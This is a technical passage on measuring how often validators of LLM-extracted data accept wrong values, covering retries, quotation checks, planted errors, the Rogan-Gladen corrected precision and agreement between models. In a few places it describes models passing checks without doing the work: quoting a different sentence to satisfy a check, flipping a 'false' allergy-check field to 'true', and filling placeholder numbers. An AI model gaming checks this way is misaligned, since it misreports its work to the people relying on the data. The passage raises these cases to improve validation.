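When a value fails a check, many pipelines send the error message back to the extractor for another attempt. Eliason and Popel (2026) did this in *Structured Schemas for Provenance-Rich, LLM-Assisted QSP Model Calibration*, where GPT-5.1 searched the literature for measurements to calibrate a model of pancreatic cancer. None of the 18 extractions they tracked passed at first. The checks triggered 50 retries, up to seven for a single extraction, before all 18 passed.

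Only one of the 24 distinct errors recorded was in the hallucination category. Nine concerned units, five concerned uncertainty ranges, four were invalid article identifiers and four were faults in code. The count leaves out repeats of the same kind of error within an extraction, so it understates the total.

The main check against invented numbers tested whether each value appeared in a quotation, but the model supplied both the value and the quotation. A separate program could look for the quotation in the cited paper, but Eliason and Popel ran it only on selected records because the full text was not always available. The routine check could pass an invented number with an invented quotation around it. After the records had passed, a human modeller still changed the input values in 46% of 37 files, though some of those changes may have been matters of judgement rather than corrections.

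Retries don't alter a model's parameters, so the extractor learns nothing lasting from them. They do select for answers that pass. If a wrong answer has a probability f of passing each time, and the model keeps giving wrong answers, the chance that one passes within k attempts is:

- 1 − (1 − f)^k

With f at 10%, this is 34% after four attempts and 57% after eight. The formula assumes independent attempts, but error messages could make the real figure higher by indicating what to change. For example, if the message is "the quotation does not contain 1,200", the easiest repair is to quote another sentence that contains 1,200.

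In *Closed-Loop Validation-Repair for Healthcare Interoperability* (Shen, 2026), three models wrote structured treatment decisions for 320 invented patients, and retries raised the share that met the schema from 89% to 99%. Nearly all the failures concerned format, such as writing "BD" instead of "BID" for "twice a day", and a retry is a reasonable way to fix those. But the schema also had fields for whether the model had checked for allergies and drug interactions, and these accepted only "true". A model that had answered "false" could pass on the next attempt by changing the word without doing the check. Shen does not report whether this happened and did not assess clinical correctness.

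Sharma saw a model satisfy a schema without using the document. When a field required a number that the paper didn't give, the model sometimes entered 0.0 or 1.0.

Retries can also produce real corrections. Wu and colleagues asked again only about the fields that had failed and supplied only the relevant part of the records. Qwen-plus then returned the accelerations in the right unit, and the final analysis matched the one based on the answer key. Without that key, they could not have told from a rising pass rate whether the values had been corrected or only changed to pass the check.

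*Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) recommends including the failed check in the new prompt, limiting the number of attempts, and stopping if the model repeats itself. For extraction, the prompt should also let the model pass by returning null. A final check left out of the error messages would be harder to pass by accident.

### Which checks catch which errors

The table assumes that the extractor quotes a genuine sentence whenever one contains its number.

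| Check | Fabricated value (830) | Value from another field (1,200) | Wrong conversion (42) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema and type | Passes | Passes | Passes unless outside a set range |
| Value occurs in the document | Caught | Passes | Caught unless 42 occurs elsewhere |
| Value occurs in a genuine quotation | Caught | Passes | Caught, but the program must convert units to accept 4.2 |
| Quotation contains a word required for the field | Caught by the quotation check | Caught if the rule is specific enough | Passes |
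| Model scores the quotation | Caught by the quotation check | Usually caught if the quotation is long enough | Uncertain without a calculation |
| Arithmetic between fields | Passes unless it breaks a rule | Caught only by a rule against reusing a number | Caught if a related field is filled |

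## Measuring and reducing false acceptance

None of these checks shows how many errors a particular pipeline lets through. The pipeline automatically produces only a rejection rate, which is hard to interpret. Suppose a validator rejects 6% of the values extracted from a stack of dam licences. The extractor may have been right 94% of the time, with the validator catching every error. Or it may have been right only 80% of the time, with the validator accepting 98% of the correct values and 78% of the wrong ones. The rejection rate is the same in both cases, but in the second about one in six accepted values is wrong.

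Some large projects rely on a figure of this kind. Barahmand, Tokheim and colleagues (2026), in *A large-scale, LLM-assisted and validated dataset of biomass and waste conversion technologies*, used GPT-4o mini to find which raw materials were processed in 121,365 publications. The same model, with a different prompt, then rechecked the records that simple rules had marked as doubtful. If the two passes differed too often, they planned to do more automated cleaning before any manual review. Records that passed the rules, or that the model left unchanged, went into the dataset without further review. A low mismatch rate could mean that the first pass was accurate or that the second repeated its mistakes.

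### What agreement leaves out

Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, shows why agreement cannot separate these two explanations. Each system's answer is the true value plus an error that the systems share and an error of its own:

- extractor's answer = true value + shared error + extractor's own error
- validator's answer = true value + shared error + validator's own error

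Subtracting one system's value from the other's cancels both the true value and the error they share. If both systems give 1,200 as the dam's mean annual flow, they agree, regardless of the figure in the licence. The same is true of a validator that answers only yes or no, since a "yes" agrees with the extractor's value.

Gun measured the effect in 15,600 annual reports of American companies. Four open-weight models searched the reports for numerical limits that lenders had set on a company's finances, such as a maximum ratio of debt to earnings. Two other language models then read 220 reports in which all four had found no limit, and 16 of those reports did state one. All 16 misses came from rules that the four models shared. In five cases, the pipeline had not selected the relevant passage, so no model read it. In another case, all four models found the limit, but a quotation check discarded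 it because the sentence ran across a page break.

After adjusting for how the reports were sampled, Gun estimated that about 5% of the unanimous "no limit" results were wrong. A standard statistical model that infers accuracy from agreement alone had given a chance of error below one in 10,000.

### A test with known answers

To tell good extraction from a permissive validator, a team needs values it already knows to be right or wrong. The most realistic ones come from the extractor. A person labels a random sample of its output against the documents, and the validator judges the same values without the labels. This gives a good estimate of t, but often too few errors to estimate f. At 95% precision, finding 60 wrong values means labeling about 1,200.

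Planting errors solves the shortage. Each planted error should have a *matched control*, a correct value that resembles it as closely as possible. The dam example gives four pairs:

| Type of error | Planted error | Matched correct control |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated value | Mean annual flow of 830, in a licence that gives none | Mean annual flow of 830, in a licence that states it |
| Value from another field | Mean annual flow of 1,200 | Turbine capacity of 1,200 |
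| Wrong conversion | Minimum flow of 42 cubic metres per second | Minimum flow of 4.2 cubic metres per second |
| Wrong null | Null for the minimum flow | Null for the mean annual flow |

The two values of 1,200 come from the same sentence, so a validator can only get both right by working out what the number describes. A validator that rejects anything unusual would catch the planted errors but would also reject the controls.

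Fields that a person has confirmed to be blank provide natural errors without further labeling, because any value the extractor returns for one of them is wrong.

A perfect score on a small test proves less than it seems to. If a validator accepts a share f of all errors, the chance that it accepts none of n planted errors is (1 − f)^n. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest f that is still compatible with a perfect score at 95% confidence:

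- upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 60 planted errors and no false acceptances, the upper limit on f is about 5%. If the 60 consist of 20 errors of each of three kinds, the limit for any one kind is about 14%. Ruling out an f above 1% takes about 300 planted errors. These figures assume independent errors. Sixty errors planted in six licences from the same operator provide less evidence than 60 independent ones, because a validator that misreads a standard phrase once will probably misread it every time.

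A poor score is also imprecise. A validator that accepts 45 of 60 planted errors has an estimated f of 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 84%.

Measuring each kind of error separately helps a team choose a remedy. If fabricated values get through, a text search is the obvious addition. Misplaced values need a field-specific rule or perhaps a validator from another model family, and missed facts need a separate verdict on each fact.

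### Subtracting false alarms from catches

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, used matched controls to test whether models detect when an answer cites an outdated document. This error can arise in a dam database whenever a new licence replaces an old one.

The test used 48 cases in which one internet technical standard had replaced another. Each case had one wrong answer, which cited the old standard after its replacement, and three correct answers. One correct answer cited the new standard, and another cited the old standard on a date before the new one existed. The third, called a *decoy*, cited a standard that a newer document had updated but not replaced. A wrong answer counted as caught only if the model gave the right reason for rejecting it.

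The table shows the results when the models had the title, date and abstract of both documents.

| Model | Wrong answers caught | Decoys wrongly flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46 of 48 | 8 of 48 | 79 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 77 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 of 48 | 9 of 48 | 58 points |
| Gemma 4 26B | 31 of 48 | 6 of 48 | 52 points |

The share of errors caught is 1 − f and the share of false alarms is 1 − t, so the difference between them is t − f. A model that flagged everything or nothing would score zero.

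A pilot run showed why the subtraction is necessary. Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48 wrong answers, about as many as the stronger models. But it also flagged 43 of the 48 correct answers that cited an old standard before its replacement existed, which gave it a score of −2 points. It was flagging old standards regardless of the date. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced those false alarms to 5.

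Scoring objections by their reason also mattered. Claude objected to 19 of the 48 answers that cited the new standard, but never on the grounds that the standard was out of date. Counting every objection would have made Claude look far worse at this task than it was.

Tests can also overstate a validator's ability by giving it better information than it will have in use. With a correct record of which standards had been replaced, all four models caught 47 or 48 of the wrong answers, as a simple lookup would. Shah and colleagues then removed half of the replacements from the record, so it listed those 24 old standards as still in force. Gemini had caught 23 of the 24 from the documents alone, but with the incomplete record it caught only 1. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude from 17 to 9 and Gemma from 13 to 0. The models still had both documents in the prompt, but in most of the missed cases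 they raised no objection.

Warning the models that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for every model except Gemma, but the false alarms on decoys also returned. A validator for dam licences should therefore be tested with the same metadata and chunks it will receive in the pipeline. The sizes of these drops are uncertain because they come from 24 cases in one collection. In the pilot, which used a different set of missing replacements, Claude lost only one of 11 catches.

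### Audits by other models

Labelling by hand is slow, so some researchers have other models audit the accepted values. Gun (2026) did this in *From Prompt to Variable* for economic shocks, such as the 2008 financial crisis, that four models had extracted from the risk sections of annual reports. The original pipeline discarded a model's whole response for a section if any part failed a check. Judging each part separately raised the share of sections with usable results from all four models from 77.6% to 98.6%. Gun then had to find out whether the recovered records were worse than those the original pipeline had accepted.

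Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol each judged 150 recovered and 150 previously accepted records without knowing which were which. Claude rated 28% of the recovered records and 32% of the previously accepted ones fully valid, while GPT rated 25% and 31% fully valid. Neither difference was statistically detectable, but the samples were too small to rule out a real drop in validity of 10 percentage points. A second audit compared 200 records that came from reading more sections of each report with 200 other records, and it did not detect a drop either.

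Validity was low in every group, which is more striking than the small differences between groups. Across both audits, only 25% to 44% of records met the full definition, although every record had passed the pipeline's checks. In the first audit, both models judged that the quotation supported the event in at least 96% of records. Most failures involved other requirements, such as the requirement that the event had actually affected the company, not just that it might. Without that requirement, Claude accepted about 61% of records in the first audit. The audit's definition was also somewhat stricter than the extraction prompt, but Gun found this explained only a small part of the low validity.

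Gun tested the two auditors by planting clear defects in 90 records, and both rejected all 90. But they disagreed on 14% of the 700 natural records, or about 98, so at least one of them was wrong about each of those. A perfect score on planted errors evidently does not carry over to borderline cases.

Planted errors are often easier to catch because they leave traces that natural errors lack, such as the decimals in Panda's altered financial statements or the mismatched quotations in the satellite study. An f measured on planted errors is therefore probably a minimum. But natural errors can also be easier to catch, and the clinical judges of Fox and colleagues flagged a larger share of real omissions than of constructed ones. A better test uses wrong values that the extractor itself returned, with the quotations it gave for them.

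Without human labels, nobody knows how often both auditors are wrong about the same record. In a separate exercise, Gun compared the same two models with two people at judging whether 100 edited quotations had kept their meaning. The models agreed on 86, but both people chose a different label for six of those. Running one model twice is even less informative. Claude's two runs agreed on 95% to 97% of verdicts, yet GPT accepted only 42 of 60 records that Claude had accepted both times.

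An auditor can also make more mistakes than it finds. In the study of lending limits, a model reader contradicted the unanimous answer of twelve other models on 11 documents. Gun read the documents and found that seven of the disagreements were the reader's mistakes, two were real misses by the twelve models, and two were unclear.

Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, checked their automatic marker, Gemini, against people. Gemini marked data that three models had extracted from 58 clinical trials, and two reviewers labelled 900 of the fields without seeing its marks. The human and model labels matched 96% of the time. But Gemini had the correct answer beside each extracted value, so its task was much easier than a validator's.

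### Estimating precision from the acceptance rate

Once a test has measured t and f, the share of values accepted, a, can be turned into an estimate of the extractor's precision, p. Accepted values are either correct or wrong:

- a = pt + (1 − p)f = f + p(t − f)

Solving for p gives the *corrected precision*:

- p = (a − f) / (t − f)

Rogan and Gladen published an equivalent formula in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models, using the judge's sensitivity for t and its specificity for 1 − f.

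Suppose a validator accepts 94% of the values from a new batch of licences. If t = 0.96 and f = 0.75, the corrected precision of the whole batch is 0.19/0.21, or about 90%. If f = 0.80, it is 0.14/0.16, or about 88%. Multiplying these figures by t/a gives the precision of the accepted values, which is about 92% in the first case and 89% in the second.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate is unstable when t and f are close together. In the example with f = 0.75, raising t from 0.96 to 0.98 lowers the corrected precision from 90% to 83%. If f is estimated from 60 planted errors, its confidence interval alone gives a corrected precision between 83% and 94%. Checking 60 random values by hand and finding 54 correct would give a similar range, 80% to 95%. With a validator this weak, the correction is worth doing mainly if the team can reuse the same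 t and f on many batches.

Too few labelled errors can make the result meaningless. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applies the correction to the share of recommended items that are missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Reusing t and f also assumes that they stay the same on new data. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but it worked well for their programming feedback. They used human labels for a few feedback-writing models to estimate each judge's rates, and then predicted the precision of other models. Their largest error was 1.2 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for their best veto rule. But all of those models were doing the same task on the same student programs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) goes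 further. It takes error rates measured on comparisons that involved AI-written reviews and applies them to pairs of human reviews. The paper describes this as plausible but untested.

In extraction, f averages over different kinds of error, so it changes when the mix of errors changes. Suppose a validator accepts 20% of fabricated values, 90% of misplaced ones and 40% of wrong conversions. A test with equal numbers of each gives an f of 50%. If 80% of the real errors are misplaced values and the rest are split evenly, the true f is 78%. Switching to a better extractor can also raise f, since its remaining errors may be more convincing. The old f would then be too low, which would make the corrected precision too high. Labelling a few dozen fresh values after any change of extractor, prompt or document type would reveal a large shift in f, but not a small one.

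### Two extractors and a human reviewer

A pipeline can have a second model extract a value independently instead of asking it to approve the first model's answer. Systematic reviews of medical research traditionally do this with two people, who then resolve any disagreements. With two models, a person only needs to look at the fields where the answers differ.

In *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus extracted 23 fields from reports of clinical trials. They gave the same answer for 342 of 391 test fields, and 94% of those answers were correct. On the other 49 fields, GPT-4-turbo was right 41% of the time and Claude 50%. A person who reviewed only those 49 fields, an eighth of the total, would see more than half of either model's errors but would miss about 20 wrong answers on which the models agreed.

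The researchers also showed each model the other's answer and asked for a critique. This turned 25 of the 49 disagreements into agreements, but only 76% of the newly agreed answers were correct. A person should still review these fields, because the new agreement hides the original disagreement, which is a useful warning.

Newer models also make many of the same mistakes as each other. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract 384 fields from eight studies of repeat knee-ligament surgery. Both were fully correct on 315. GPT-5.2 was less than fully correct on 56 fields and Gemini on 58. If their errors had been independent, they would have overlapped on about 8 fields, but they overlapped on 45. Some fields are harder for any reader, which accounts for part of the overlap.

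In 28 of those 45 fields, both answers were only partly correct, often because they left out a detail. Vivekanantha and colleagues count these as agreements, so a rule that sends only disagreements to a person would miss them. Their headline figure for fields where at least one model was fully correct is 95.1%, but their table gives 339 of 384, or 88.3%.

Agreement between models is a more reliable sign of accuracy for simple fields than for complex ones. *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* (Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on 22 fields from 91 papers about AI in brain imaging. The models were unanimous on 910 of 1,994 items. Of those answers, 85.8% matched the experts' wording exactly and 95.3% matched in meaning, which left 43 wrong. The rate of exact matches among unanimous answers was 96.6% for simple fields, 73.2% for moderately complex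 ones and 38.1% for the most complex. The last figure comes from only 21 items, because the models rarely agreed on complex fields.

Sanlier and colleagues simulated a workflow that accepted answers all four models shared, gave a quick human check to answers three of them shared, and sent the rest for full review. In the simulation, this cut the reviewers' work by about 59%. That figure depends on the unmeasured assumption that a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full review.

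Extra models can improve the extraction as well as flag doubtful fields. When Li and colleagues merged the answers of three models, precision rose by an average of 2.0 percentage points and recall by 5.9. Having each model review its own answers raised precision by only 0.1 points and recall by 1.8.

Someone also has to check a sample of the fields on which the models agree, to find the errors they share. The study of lending limits suggests concentrating on agreed nulls, especially in reports with a loan agreement attached. When all four models found a limit, the readers confirmed it in 138 of 140 reports, so Gun's shared errors were mostly wrong nulls. In reports with a loan agreement attached, 11 of 60 unanimous nulls were wrong, compared with 5 of 120 in reports without one. The equivalent for the dam database would be to sample agreed nulls for minimum flow, which licences usually set,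 more heavily than agreed nulls for mean annual flow.

The reviewer also needs the whole document. Five of the 16 missed limits were in text that the pipeline did not select, so a reviewer who saw only the selected passages would have missed them too.
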